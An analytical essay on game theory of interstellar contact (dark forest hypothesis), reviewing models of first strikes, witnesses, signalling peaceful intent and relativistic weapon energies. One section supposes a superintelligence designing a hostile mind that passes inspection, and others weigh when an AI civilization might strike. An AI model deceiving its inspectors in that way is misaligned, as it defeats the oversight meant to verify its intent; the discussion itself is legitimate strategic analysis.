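Schelling's model also gives each side a reason to help the other defend itself against a surprise attack. If two distrustful partners each need a padlock on a shared vault and one can't afford his, the other should buy it for him. A country may likewise gain by paying for its enemy's alarm system. In Ou's game, better defences on both sides reduce q and raise the threshold, so both can tolerate more fear without attacking.

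### A Cold War game at first contact

In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue that contact between civilizations could set off a Hobbesian trap because they could not understand each other. They draw on the view in philosophy of language that words get their meaning from how people use them in context. A linguist can learn an unknown language by living among its speakers and watching what they do when they talk. Two civilizations exchanging radio signals over centuries could not do this, so the recipient might not understand even a sincere message.

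They conclude that contact is an underestimated risk to humanity's survival and that spreading information about another civilization's location would be dangerous. They describe their game-theoretic analysis as informal and claim only that a lack of communication "may lead players into a Hobbesian Trap". Dam describes the game as the two-player game of the Cold War applied to first contact, with war as its risk-dominant equilibrium.

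The safer choice depends mainly on whether strikes between stars would succeed as often as the Cold War game assumes, and less on whether the two civilizations can understand each other. If strikes usually fail, waiting is safer even for civilizations that cannot communicate. If strikes usually succeed, perfect translation would not help much, because a hostile civilization could also claim to be peaceful.

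The Cold War is not a clear example of the trap either, since neither superpower attacked the other. One common explanation is that each had submarines and protected missiles that would survive a surprise attack, so q was low and a first strike could not have saved the attacker from retaliation.

### A neighbour that may overtake you

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union after the Second World War before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) studies the same temptation to strike first in a computer simulation of two civilizations.

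Each civilization has a technology level that grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. At each step, the program picks one civilization at random, which then attacks, hides or does nothing. An attack always destroys a weaker target within reach and never harms a stronger one. Hiding makes a civilization look less advanced than it is. A destroyed civilization loses 1 point, and an attacker may also lose points, mainly to represent moral reluctance.

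Kuusela and Roy compared two kinds of reasoning. A simple civilization assumes that its neighbour acts at random. A more sophisticated one assumes that its neighbour is a simple reasoner with goals of its own. They then gave a strong civilization a weaker neighbour that might overtake it:

- When attacking cost nothing, the strong civilization always attacked.
- When attacking cost 0.1, the simple reasoner attacked more often the surer it was that its neighbour would overtake it.
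- At the same cost, the sophisticated reasoner never attacked if it knew that its neighbour also disliked attacking. It could see that the neighbour would have nothing to gain from attacking after it had pulled ahead.
- When the sophisticated reasoner thought there was an even chance that its neighbour had no such reluctance, it sometimes attacked. It did so up to about 23 per cent of the time when it was fairly sure that the neighbour would overtake it.

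The margin of error on that last figure is almost 25 percentage points, so the simulation is weak evidence of how often such attacks would happen. The change from never striking to sometimes striking is more informative. Doubt about the neighbour's motives was enough to make a civilization that disliked killing consider a strike. The same doubt led the weaker civilization, which had almost never hidden, to hide 30 to 50 per cent of the time.

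Kuusela and Roy also claim that selfish civilizations always create a warlike universe. The evidence for this is weaker, because it comes from runs in which attacking carried no penalty and usually achieved nothing. The strong civilization was typically too far ahead to foresee any danger from its neighbour, and it attacked about half the times it had the chance, which looks more like indifference than fear.

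The simulation differs greatly from conditions between real stars, because attacks and observations are instantaneous and each civilization knows where the other is. In Ou's terms, q is 1 for the stronger side, so its strike can't fail and bring retaliation. Only the resources an attack uses hold it back. This makes attacking more attractive than it would be if strikes could fail, but it may be a fair description of an old civilization facing a young one. An AI civilization that grows quickly would be the weaker neighbour, and its safety would depend partly on what the older one believed about its motives.

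Kuusela and Roy, like Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, leave out any other civilizations that might be watching. Dam finds the same omission in a 2026 model by Tan. In *Saved by the Dark Forest* (2024), Jebari and Asker argue that finding one neighbour would suggest there are many more, which would change the strategic problem.

### When only one side knows about the other

In practice, one civilization would probably find the other first, as usually happens in Ou's simulations. This affects whether striking first is safer, because a civilization that doesn't know about you can't attack you out of fear, and it may never find you.

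Suppose your neighbour has a 20 per cent chance of ever finding you and would certainly attack if it did. If both sides' weapons succeed 70 per cent of the time, striking first is safer only when the chance of being attacked is above 30 per cent. Here it is 20 per cent, so leaving the neighbour alone is safer. A failed strike would reveal you to a civilization that might otherwise never have found you. Hiding well makes discovery less likely, so a civilization that hides has less reason to strike.

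A weak neighbour is different because a strike on it is likely to succeed and its reply is likely to fail. Suppose your strike would succeed 99 per cent of the time and your neighbour's reply would succeed 1 per cent of the time. If you wait, it still has a 20 per cent chance of finding you, and by then its attack would succeed 70 per cent of the time. Let r be the probability that it attacks once it finds you. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.2 × 0.7 × r × M, or 0.14·r·M, while the expected loss from striking is only 0.0001·M + K.

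The choice now depends almost entirely on K. If launching a strike is a thousandth as bad for the attacker as extinction, striking is the better choice when r is above 0.8 per cent. If it is a twentieth as bad, r must be above 36 per cent. Between equals, a strike with a small K is still dangerous because it can fail and provoke retaliation. Against a weak and unsuspecting neighbour, the attacker risks almost nothing, and the decision depends on whether launching the strike is worse than the harm it might prevent.

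An aligned superintelligence would count the lives it took as part of the harm of striking. In this example, if it valued the neighbour's survival at least a seventh as much as its own civilization's, striking would never be right, even if the neighbour were certain to attack once it found that civilization.

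## How unseen third parties change the case for a strike

The comparisons so far have included only two civilizations. A civilization that has found one neighbour can't know that it has found them all, and an undetected third party may see an attack and respond.

In the earlier example, where strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time and the neighbour is as likely to attack as not, waiting carries a 35 per cent risk of death and striking 21 per cent. Now suppose that a strike also brings a 20 per cent chance that a third party destroys the attacker. The risk from striking rises to about 37 per cent, so waiting is safer. Waiting becomes the safer choice once the added risk from third parties passes about 18 per cent. Twenty civilizations are enough to pass that threshold if each has a 1 per cent chance of noticing the strike and destroying the attacker.

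*Dark Forest Theory* includes a proof that an attacker's payoff falls as the number of possible witnesses grows, but it derives its conditions for striking from the two-player game. Third parties don't always strengthen the case for restraint. One might attack you whatever you do, or destroy your neighbour before it can harm you. The case for a strike therefore depends on how strangers would behave with and without one.

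### Witnesses as a deterrent

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens?*, compares a first strike between stars with the preventive war on the Soviet Union that some Americans wanted. (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction.) In 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke such a war. Korhonen thinks their arithmetic was sound, because a war that has some chance of breaking out each year will break out eventually, and a later war would have been more destructive. But nobody could promise to stop every Soviet bomb.

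An interstellar attacker needs four things to go right if it is to escape punishment:

1. It identifies every target that matters, including colonies and distant habitats.
2. Its weapons hit those targets hard enough.
3. The victim permanently loses the ability to retaliate.
4. No third party is able and willing to attack in response.

Korhonen multiplies the four probabilities and subtracts the result from one:

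P(punished) = 1 − (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄).

If the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance of punishment is about 18.5 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 34 per cent. Governments on Earth have held back when threatened with smaller losses. Korhonen cites a study that treats the ability to destroy any ten cities as enough to deter the United States or Russia, and the ten largest American cities hold about 8 per cent of the country's people.

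The third requirement is hard to meet because a few survivors can rebuild. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people whose numbers grew by 1 per cent a year would reach seven billion in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, but that is still a short time for an attacker that wanted permanent safety.

The two-player game omits the fourth requirement. Korhonen thinks the likeliest witnesses are relatives of the victim or the attacker, such as colonies that have grown independent. They would probably be in contact with the world under attack, and would have reason to fear a civilization that exterminates its neighbours. The target may also be bait, since an old civilization worried about hostile neighbours could imitate the signals of a young one and wait to see who attacks.

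A strike is awkward for the attacker whether civilizations are far apart or close together. With a million civilizations spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart. An attack at nearly the speed of light would then arrive some 400 years after the signals that prompted it left the target, which might give the victim enough time to arm itself. If civilizations are closer together, the victim has less time but there are more witnesses.

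The 90 and 95 per cent figures in Korhonen's formula are illustrations, and multiplying them assumes that the four kinds of failure are independent. If one bad map caused all four, a 95 per cent chance of avoiding each could leave the overall chance of failure as low as 5 per cent. The formula also assumes that any failure leads to punishment, although a surviving victim still has to work out who attacked it and strike back successfully.

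Korhonen's argument includes no figure for the danger of doing nothing. An 18.5 per cent chance of being punished for a strike is a good reason to leave a harmless neighbour alone, but it is not a good reason to wait if waiting carries a 35 per cent risk of death. The argument is therefore strongest against attacking a neighbour merely because it might become dangerous one day. Korhonen also concedes that some aliens might consider it a sacred duty to eliminate "inferior" species, whatever the risk.

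### Hide, but leave the neighbour alone

Yu (2015), in *The Dark Forest Rule*, accepts Liu's advice to hide but rejects his advice to strike. Liu compares civilizations to hunters in a forest who shoot anyone they find, even a child. Yu replies that a more advanced civilization may be watching, and that a strike may lead others to look for the attacker. Yu therefore considers it safest, after discovering another civilization, to leave it alone and reduce contact with the outside world.

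This clearly distinguishes hiding from striking, but the distinction depends on how much the watchers can see. Yu supposes that they may be able to observe everything anyone does, in which case they can already see a hiding civilization and staying quiet doesn't protect it. Yu's rule makes most sense if an attack is much easier to notice than ordinary life on a quiet planet. The rule also offers little help to a civilization whose neighbour is about to attack, since leaving that neighbour alone is dangerous too.

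Jebari and Asker go further and treat the discovery of a neighbour as evidence of safety. Suppose astronomers found a civilization among the ten thousand nearest stars. If that sample were typical, a galaxy of a hundred billion stars would hold about ten million civilizations. One discovery can't fix the number precisely, but it would be surprising if the galaxy held only two civilizations and they happened to be neighbours.

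Jebari and Asker argue that, with so many civilizations around, something must be preventing them from attacking us, and that it may restrain the new neighbour too. If both sides reason this way, each thinks an attack unlikely and neither has to attack out of fear. Jebari also co-wrote the earlier paper that warned of a Hobbesian trap after contact, so he is partly replying to his own argument.

The weak step is the inference from our survival to a mechanism that restrains others. Perhaps nobody has attacked Earth because nobody dangerous has noticed it yet. Our radio signals have travelled only a little over a hundred light-years, a tiny part of the galaxy. Hiding would also explain why the neighbour has survived, but it doesn't restrain a civilization that has already found you. And only a civilization that has survived can ask why it hasn't been destroyed. Even if a mechanism exists, it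 prevents the trap only if the neighbour also believes in it.

### When every hunter would rather another did it

Third parties are more threatening in Navarro and Pereau's games. In one of them, staying hidden is "strictly dominant", meaning it is the better choice whatever anyone else does. We should expect this when an outsider destroys anyone who reveals their own position.

In another game, Navarro and Pereau examine whether an outsider would attack. Many civilizations have discovered the same planet, and each can attack it anonymously. All of them want it destroyed, but each would prefer that another civilization do it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this kind of problem in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma.

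Suppose there are N hunters. Destroying the planet is worth v to each of them, whoever does it, and launching an attack takes resources worth c, which is less than v. A hunter that attacks gets v − c, while one that waits gets v if another hunter attacks and nothing otherwise. In the equilibrium where all the hunters behave alike, each attacks with a probability that makes these two choices equally good. That happens when the chance that none of the others attacks is c/v.

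With many hunters, adding one more hardly changes the chance that nobody attacks, so that chance also approaches c/v, and the chance that at least one hunter attacks approaches 1 − c/v.

For example, suppose the downside of attacking is a tenth of the benefit. With two hunters, each attacks 90 per cent of the time, and the planet has a 1 per cent chance of survival. With a hundred, each attacks only about 2 per cent of the time, but the planet's chance of survival is still just under 10 per cent.

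Each hunter here would like to do the opposite of the others, unlike in the previous section's stag hunt, where a civilization does best by matching its neighbour. With two players, the volunteer's dilemma becomes the game of chicken, as *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* (2024) explains for a version in which volunteers share the burden.

Navarro and Pereau conclude that a "world-killer will always emerge", but in this equilibrium the probability of an attack is below one unless c, the attacker's loss from striking, is zero. The result also depends on every hunter wanting the planet destroyed. If witnesses might punish an attacker, that risk adds to c. When c is nine tenths of what a hunter gains from the planet's destruction, the chance that anybody attacks falls to about 10 per cent, and when c is larger than that gain, nobody attacks.

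The same reasoning weakens deterrence by witnesses. Punishing an attacker would make every witness safer, but whoever does it risks failing or revealing itself to still more strangers, so each witness has a reason to leave the job to someone else. Korhonen's partial answer is that the attacker has already shown its weapons and its willingness to use them. That makes punishing it a better risk than attacking an unknown neighbour, but each witness still has a reason to wait.

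### How much ignorance a strike can tolerate

Dam, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, considers a civilization that has no reliable theory of what unseen third parties would do. Of the sixteen treatments Dam compares, ten assume what Dam calls a closed roster, in which everyone who matters is known. On an open roster, a civilization can never be sure that it hasn't missed somebody nearby.

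In Dam's model, a civilization that has located a neighbour can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. It aims to survive for as many time steps as possible on average. An unseen civilization "acts" if it attacks the first civilization, helps it survive or strikes the neighbour.

Suppose one course would be better than another if nobody unseen acted. Dam asks how likely unseen action can be before the choice might change. The course is certain to remain better on average, whatever else the civilization believes, only while that probability is no greater than

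m / (m + a(n − 1)).

The symbols are:

- m is the number of extra steps the better course gives on average when nobody unseen acts.
- a is the chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks.
- n is the number of steps after the first.

Unseen civilizations can add at most a(n − 1) to the other course's advantage. In the worst case, they destroy a civilization that takes the otherwise better course almost as soon as they can respond, and protect one that takes the other course for the rest of the period. If w is the probability that an unseen civilization acts, the otherwise better course gains m with probability 1 − w and loses up to a(n − 1) with probability w. The threshold is the value of w at which (1 − w)m equals w·a(n − 1).

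Dam's main example is a neighbour that is certain to attack in every step after the first. Its attacks succeed 99 per cent of the time, and a strike on it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The civilization's chance of surviving a step without an attack, a, is 0.9. Over two later steps, the civilization survives an average of 2.63 of the three steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. The difference, m, is 0.72, and a(n − 1) is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.9), or about 0.445.

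The thresholds over longer periods, and the ones that apply if unseen civilizations never help, are:

| Later steps | If unseen civilizations may attack or help | If they never help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

Over two hundred steps, a 4 per cent chance that an unseen third party acts is enough to cast doubt on the case for striking, even against a neighbour that is certain to attack.

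The fall in the threshold is less dramatic than it sounds, because it assumes a civilization with a 10 per cent chance of perishing in every step. Such a civilization can't gain much from a strike in the long run, whereas a powerful helper could keep it alive throughout. If the chance were one in a thousand, which might be more realistic for a secure AI civilization, the threshold over two hundred steps would be about 0.45. It would still fall towards zero over long enough periods, unless there is a limit to how much a helper can do.

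A probability above the threshold means only that some belief about the strangers would make striking wrong, and that belief may be far-fetched. In the two-step example, the strangers would have to destroy the aggressor before it attacks, protect the civilization if it waits and destroy the civilization if it strikes. If they only punished a strike, they would have to succeed about 99 per cent of the time to make waiting better, because waiting means almost certain death. Strangers who would behave the same way whatever the civilization did wouldn't change the choice.

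Ignorance matters far more when the neighbour is only suspected of being an aggressor, which is the case the dark forest argument is mostly about. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that it is the same aggressor and a 95 per cent chance that it would never attack anyone, even after a failed strike. Then m is a twentieth as large, and the two-step threshold drops from 0.445 to just under 0.04. If the chance of an aggressor is 20 per cent, the threshold is about 0.14.

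Dam also proves the stronger result that a civilization can't be certain its chosen course is better over two or more later steps unless it has observed that the alternative would destroy it. Even if it knows that its neighbour will attack, an unseen protector might be about to stop the aggressor. But people often choose sensibly without certainty, so the thresholds are more useful for deciding what to do.

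### How a strike can drive off a stronger enemy

Witnesses can sometimes make a strike safer for its author. Dam calls one way this can happen displacement.

Suppose a strong hostile civilization has already located you and can make only one attack, with a 99 per cent chance of success. A weak one, whose attack would have a 10 per cent chance, hasn't noticed you. Your strike on a third civilization reveals you to the weak one, which attacks first. The strong one now has less reason to attack you, because you may already be destroyed when its weapon arrives, so it attacks somebody else.

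In Dam's example, attacking you is worth 0.891 to the strong civilization if you have done nothing, but 0.803 if the weak one will attack you first. The strong civilization's best alternative target is worth 0.847, so your strike leads it to choose that target instead. You survive for an average of 4.87 of the seven steps, compared with 1.97 if you had done nothing. The strike helps you even though the civilization you struck was no threat to you and the strong one was never afraid of you.

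Ecologists have found a similar effect among animals, where predators that interfere with each other can leave their prey safer. But nobody could plan a strike around this effect, because you would need to know how strong both hidden enemies were and what other targets they had, and the value of the alternative target would have to fall in the narrow range between 0.803 and 0.891. The benefit also comes from being noticed, so collaborating with the neighbour could displace the strong attacker just as well if it revealed you to the weak one. Displacement shows that a strike doesn't always make the civilization that launches it less safe, but it is a poor reason to strike.

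### What Dam leaves open

Dam states that "the results recommend no course". The same kind of threshold applies to the choice between restraint and collaboration. With a neighbour that returns every collaboration, the threshold for collaborating is 0.459 over sixty later steps. It rises to 0.85 if unseen civilizations never help, while the threshold for striking always stays below one half. This favours collaborating with a reliable partner, but it doesn't show whether a particular neighbour is reliable.

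The model doesn't estimate how likely unseen civilizations are to exist or to act, so we can't use it to tell which side of a threshold we are on. It also doesn't explain why anyone would help a stranger, since Dam only assumes that some civilizations may value another's survival. If help is much rarer than harm, the last column of the table is the better guide.

In Dam's examples, a strike has no downside for the attacker unless it destroys the attacker, and each attack either kills its target or does nothing. Unseen civilizations can strike the neighbour but can't help it or trick it into attacking. The model counts only the decision-maker's own survival, so its thresholds leave out any reluctance to kill, which would be a further reason for restraint.

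### What a better map would change

An aligned superintelligence could search the space around it much more thoroughly than we can, and it would gain from doing so. Suppose one step is twenty years, the time light takes to reach a neighbour ten light-years away and return. If the superintelligence is right that it has missed nobody within fifty light-years, no stranger can respond to a strike for at least a hundred years, or five steps. By Dam's calculations, the threshold against the known aggressor over six later steps then rises from 0.398 to 0.768.

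The benefit fades over longer periods. Over two hundred steps, or four thousand years, the threshold in the same example rises only from 0.039 to 0.040. Strangers outside the mapped region have plenty of time to respond, so a superintelligence that plans for thousands of years has more reason to worry about them than one that plans for a century. An attack launched long ago could also arrive at any time, but a strike on the neighbour wouldn't have provoked it.

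A survey is also most likely to miss the civilizations that hide best, which include the hunters if the dark forest hypothesis is true. A superintelligence that finds no one else within fifty light-years therefore has good evidence that there are no conspicuous civilizations in that region, but it can be less sure that there are no dangerous ones.

If a civilization's only reason to strike is a 5 per cent suspicion of its neighbour, and it has no idea how unseen third parties would behave, it needs to be more than 96 per cent sure that none of them will act over the next two steps before striking. Searching longer would improve its estimate, but it would also give the neighbour more time to grow. A longer search is therefore worth the risk only if the neighbour can't become much more dangerous before the search ends.

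## Whether distant civilizations can prove peaceful intent

Kuusela and Roy's simulation suggests that doubt about a neighbour's motives can tempt even a reluctant civilization to strike. A peaceful civilization therefore has a lot to gain from proving that it is peaceful, but a hostile one also gains from convincing others that it is peaceful.

### Why a declaration of peace changes nothing

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it requires no sacrifice and doesn't bind the sender to anything. "We come in peace" is cheap talk. It should change a listener's mind only if a peaceful civilization is more likely to send it than a hostile one.

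Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that another civilization is hostile, and then receives a declaration of peace from it. If every civilization, hostile or peaceful, would send this message, the chance is still 10 per cent. If all peaceful civilizations but only half of hostile ones would send it, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. But a hostile civilization has a good reason to send it, since a neighbour is easier to attack if it believes the message. *Dark Forest Theory* makes the first case, in which the message doesn't change the listener's estimate, one of its five conditions for a dark forest.

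The same problem affects two civilizations that would attack only out of fear. Both would prefer peace, but neither can prove this by promising to hold back. A civilization that had already decided to strike would make the same promise, to keep its neighbour from firing first.

### Signals that a hostile sender would not pay for

The standard way to analyse whether a civilization can prove peaceful intent is as a signalling game. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) defines this as a game in which players act in sequence and see each other's actions, but each has private information, called its type. Here a civilization's type is peaceful or hostile. A costly signal is an action burdensome enough that only one type is willing to take it. In the economist Michael Spence's example, employers can learn something about a student from a degree because able students find it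 easier to get one.

Let T be what the neighbour's trust is worth to the sender. Ou shows that peaceful civilizations will signal and hostile ones won't, with neither wanting to change, exactly when

cost to a peaceful sender ≤ T ≤ cost to a hostile sender.

Suppose being trusted is worth 10 units of resources to any civilization. If a signal takes a peaceful civilization 4 units to send and a hostile one 15, only the peaceful one gains by sending it, so the signal is evidence of peaceful intent. If it takes both of them 4 units, hostile civilizations send it too and it doesn't distinguish them. If it takes a peaceful civilization 12 units and a hostile one 15, neither sends it. A signal therefore doesn't prove peaceful intent just because it takes a lot of resources. An enormous beacon would show that its builder was rich, but a hostile civilization could build the same beacon with the same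 resources.

Trust may also be worth more to a hostile civilization than to a peaceful one, because the hostile one gains an unguarded target as well as safety. If trust is worth 20 to it, having to give up 15 to earn that trust no longer deters it.

When the signal works, every peaceful civilization sends it, so a silent one must be hostile. This inference could endanger a young civilization that is peaceful but doesn't know what signal its neighbours expect. Ou's model has only two types of civilization and leaves out this case. If many silent civilizations don't know about the signal, silence is only weak evidence of hostility.

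A civilization that proves it is completely peaceful can weaken its own deterrence. Deterrence depends on opponents being unsure how far the other side would go, and a neighbour that knew a civilization would never use a weapon would also know that it would never retaliate. The civilization would need to prove that it won't strike first but would strike back, which is harder because it has to keep its weapons.

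### Disarmament, gifts and inspection

Ou suggests that a civilization might signal peaceful intent by disarming irreversibly, giving away resources or disclosing technology, but leaves open whether any of these would work between stars.

Disarmament looks like a promising way to prove peaceful intent because it removes the weapons a hostile civilization would need, but it also makes the disarmed civilization safer to attack. Suppose strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time, and launching one is a thousandth as bad for the attacker as extinction. If two civilizations are both armed, each should strike only if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is above about 30 per cent.

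Suppose you disarm, but your neighbour thinks there is a probability h that you have hidden some weapons and will use them. If it waits, it has a 0.7h chance of dying. If it strikes, it dies only if you did hide weapons, its strike fails and your reply succeeds, a 0.21h chance. If launching a strike is a thousandth as bad as extinction, striking is better when 0.49h exceeds 0.001, which means h is above about 0.2 per cent. A neighbour that tolerated a 10 per cent chance of attack while you were armed might therefore strike you over a 1 per cent chance that your disarmament was fake. If launching a strike were a twentieth as bad as extinction, h would have to be above about 10 per cent, so disarming makes more sense when the neighbour is reluctant to attack.

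If you dismantled your weapons, a neighbour fifty light-years away would see it fifty years later, and it couldn't see any weapons you had buried. You could also rebuild your arsenal during the hundred years between announcing that you had disarmed and receiving a reply.

Knowledge is easier to send. In *SETI and Altruism*, a dialogue with the science writer Keith Cooper, Gilster (2020) imagines a beacon that points to an "Encyclopedia Galactica", sent by a society that wants to share what it knows. But copying an encyclopedia takes almost no effort, and a hostile civilization could send one too. A gift of knowledge is a credible signal of peaceful intent only if the recipient can use it in a way that a hostile sender would regret.

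The best gift would therefore help the recipient defend itself against the sender. Sending it would ruin a hostile civilization's plans and do little harm to a peaceful one, much as Schelling's country gains by paying for its enemy's alarm system. But a recipient with a good enough shield could attack the sender without fearing retaliation. The recipient would also have to trust a stranger's blueprint, which might describe a trap, unless it built only what it fully understood.

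A physical gift would alarm its recipients because it would look like a weapon until it slowed down. A one-kilogram parcel travelling at a tenth of the speed of light carries about as much energy as 100,000 tons of TNT.

The third possible way to prove peaceful intent is to allow inspections. A probe travelling at a tenth of light speed would take five hundred years to reach a neighbour fifty light-years away, and each of its reports would take another fifty years to come back. An attack travelling at nearly the speed of light would arrive just after the news of its launch. The warning time would be less than six years at 90 per cent of light speed and fifty years at half light speed. Inspectors would therefore have to show both that their hosts have no weapons and that they won't build any for decades.

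The hosts could also deceive the inspectors, but deception may leave traces. Noor and Payró (2026), in *Deception Under the Veil of Noise*, model a predator that approaches its prey under cover of a forest's natural noise. Each noise is independent of the ones before it unless there is a predator, in which case a streak of noise becomes more likely to continue the longer it lasts. A civilization might look for similar streaks in unexplained signals from its neighbour. However, it would need to know what the natural noise was like, and a neighbour that did nothing suspicious until it attacked would leave no streak.

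Any proof that requires a conversation is also slow. Three rounds of questions and answers with a neighbour fifty light-years away take three hundred years. If the neighbour has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of becoming able to destroy you, there is a 26 per cent chance that it will gain that ability before the conversation ends.

### Restraint through repeated dealings

Civilizations might not need proof of peaceful intent if each has something to lose by attacking. Patient neighbours can keep the peace by threatening to answer one attack with attacks in every later round, and the payoffs determine how patient they must be. Suppose each gets w per round when both hold back and p when both attack, and one that attacks while the other holds back gets g, where g > w > p.

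Let δ be how much a civilization values the next round compared with this one. Holding back forever is worth w/(1 − δ). Attacking is worth g now and p in every later round, which comes to g + δp/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

δ ≥ (g − w)/(g − p).

If the round trip for light takes τ years and a civilization discounts the future at a rate r per year, δ is at most e^(−rτ), and the condition becomes

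r·τ ≤ log((g − p)/(g − w)),

where log is the natural logarithm.

For a neighbour fifty light-years away, τ is 100 years. If g is 3, w is 2 and p is 0, restraint holds as long as r·τ is at most log 3, or about 1.1. So the highest discount rate at which restraint holds is about 1.1 per cent a year. It holds at 0.1 per cent, where r·τ is 0.1, but fails at 2 per cent, where r·τ is 2.

These figures are based on the assumption that the victim survives to retaliate. Suppose instead that an attack destroys the victim with probability q, in which case the attacker gets 2 per round, as it did in peace. The attacker's average payoff in later rounds rises from 0 to 2q, and the limit becomes log(3 − 2q). If q is 0.7, the limit is 0.47, so restraint requires a discount rate below about half a per cent. If q is 0.95, the limit is about 0.095, and even a rate of 0.1 per cent is slightly too high.

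The discount rate reflects the risk of extinction as well as impatience. Even a civilization that cares equally about every century has to allow for the chance that it or its neighbour will disappear. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year adds about 0.1 percentage points to the rate. Both civilizations' rates must also be low enough to meet the condition. A patient civilization can't rely on a neighbour that discounts at 2 per cent, and the neighbour's patience may be as hard to verify as its peaceful intent.

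Permanent retaliation also makes mistakes dangerous. A civilization that blames its neighbour for someone else's attack starts a war that never ends. In Dam's example, a hostile civilization tricks others into attacking their neighbours. A limited punishment would do less damage after a mistake, but it would also deter less.

A record of good behaviour can still be useful. In one of Dam's examples, a civilization has a 30 per cent chance of surviving each step alone and 90 per cent with its partner's help. After five steps of mutual help, it can be certain that no plan that began with a strike would have been better. With a neighbour fifty light-years away, that would take at least five hundred years. The certainty also depends on assuming that only the partner could have helped, so it disappears if striking might have won the civilization other allies. Even with the record, the civilization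 can't tell what its partner will do next.

### What a superintelligence could add

A superintelligence could make restraint easier to sustain by caring more about the distant future. It could probably also decode messages better and check them against what its telescopes show. A long message gives a liar more chances to contradict itself, but a capable liar could avoid this by inventing a consistent history.

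The situation would change more if civilizations could predict each other's decisions. Inverse's *What game theory tells us about messaging aliens* describes work by Fischer and Avrashi, who argue that people cooperate more when they expect others to make the same choice. On this view, a message to aliens should convince them that we think as they do.

Suppose the payoffs are as above, and a civilization gets 0 if it holds back and its neighbour attacks. If s is the probability that both make the same choice, holding back is worth 2s on average and attacking is worth 3(1 − s), so holding back is better when s is above 0.6. A sceptic would say that the neighbour chooses independently, and that attacking is never worse, whatever the neighbour does. This objection is weakest if both civilizations run the same program, because they then can't choose differently in the same situation.

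In computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz's model of "program equilibrium", each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. A program could hold back if the other one is identical and attack if it isn't. If both players submit this program, neither gains by switching to one that attacks, because the other would attack too. This allows cooperation even in a single encounter, where later punishment is impossible.

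If peaceful programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, two that are written differently would attack each other. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends earlier work by Oesterheld that makes cooperation less dependent on an exact match. It also lets players reveal private information on certain conditions, and gives examples where this leads to better outcomes than when players can only reveal it unconditionally. For instance, a civilization might disclose the location of its weapons only to a neighbour whose program rules out using that information to attack.

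These results assume that each player reads the program that the other will actually run. We can infer that the method fails over radio, because a hostile civilization could send the code of a peaceful AI and run different code, which makes the code only more cheap talk. Somebody would have to inspect the machine itself, check that no other machine controls weapons, and make sure that nobody changes the inspected machine afterwards.

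Even with access to the right machine, inspectors may be unable to tell what it will do. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a particular thing, such as launch a weapon. A civilization that wanted its neighbours' trust could get around this by building a simple system and supplying a proof of what it would do, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. However, engineers can currently prove such things only about fairly limited programs, and nobody knows how to state "this system has peaceful aims" precisely enough to prove it about a large AI that learned its behaviour from data.

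### A deceiver gains from the same tools

A superintelligence that can inspect other minds can probably also design a hostile mind that passes inspection. Suppose a peaceful AI always passes, and the inspector initially puts the chance that another AI is hostile at 10 per cent. If a tenth of hostile AIs also pass, a pass lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If half of them pass, it falls only to about 5 per cent, and if all of them pass, it stays at 10 per cent. Better technology therefore makes peaceful intent easier to prove only if it improves inspection faster than deception.

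An older civilization would probably be better at inspecting a younger one than the reverse. A young AI civilization might therefore be able to reassure an older neighbour, even though the neighbour couldn't offer equally convincing evidence in return. One-sided reassurance could still prevent a strike, because the older civilization is the one able to launch it. But the inspection would reveal the young civilization's weaknesses, which a hostile inspector could use.

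Because an aligned superintelligence pursues what humanity would endorse, it can't prove that it will stay peaceful just by showing that it is aligned. It would also have to show that humanity will never endorse an attack, or that it would refuse to carry one out.

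## Whether an attack across interstellar space would succeed

The case for striking first depends on q, the chance that a strike destroys its target, and the examples so far have assumed values such as 0.7. Nobody has tested an interstellar weapon. The fastest spacecraft humanity has built, the Parker Solar Probe, reached about 0.06 per cent of the speed of light. Known physics still limits what an attacker could do, and limits it much more against a civilization spread over many stars than against a single planet.

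### The energy of a fast projectile

The kinetic energy of an object close to the speed of light is

E = (γ − 1)·m·c², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

Here m is the object's mass, v its speed and c the speed of light. At 99 per cent of light speed γ is about 7.1, so a one-tonne projectile carries about 5.5 × 10²⁰ joules, roughly as much energy as humanity uses in a year. Korhonen puts it at 131 billion tons of TNT, twenty times his figure for all the world's nuclear weapons. Slower objects are dangerous too. In *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight* (2016), the physicist Philip Lubin calculates that a spacecraft at 30 per cent of light speed would carry about a megaton per kilogram, some 200 times as much per kilogram as a modern nuclear weapon.

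Even so, one tonne would deliver far less energy than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. *Assessments of the energy, mass and size of the Chicxulub Impactor* (Durand-Manterola and Cordero-Tercero, 2014) uses the size of the crater to estimate that impact's energy at between 1.3 × 10²⁴ and 5.8 × 10²⁵ joules. A simpler calculation in *Interception of a bolide ?* (2023), for an asteroid ten kilometres wide, gives about 10²⁴ joules.

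To match the first range, an attacker would need to launch between 2,400 and 106,000 tonnes at 99 per cent of light speed. An iron cube with the smaller mass would be less than seven metres on a side. Launching it would take more energy than humanity would use in 2,000 years at the present rate, but the Sun emits that much in less than four thousandths of a second. A civilization that captured most of its star's light would have more than enough energy for the launch.

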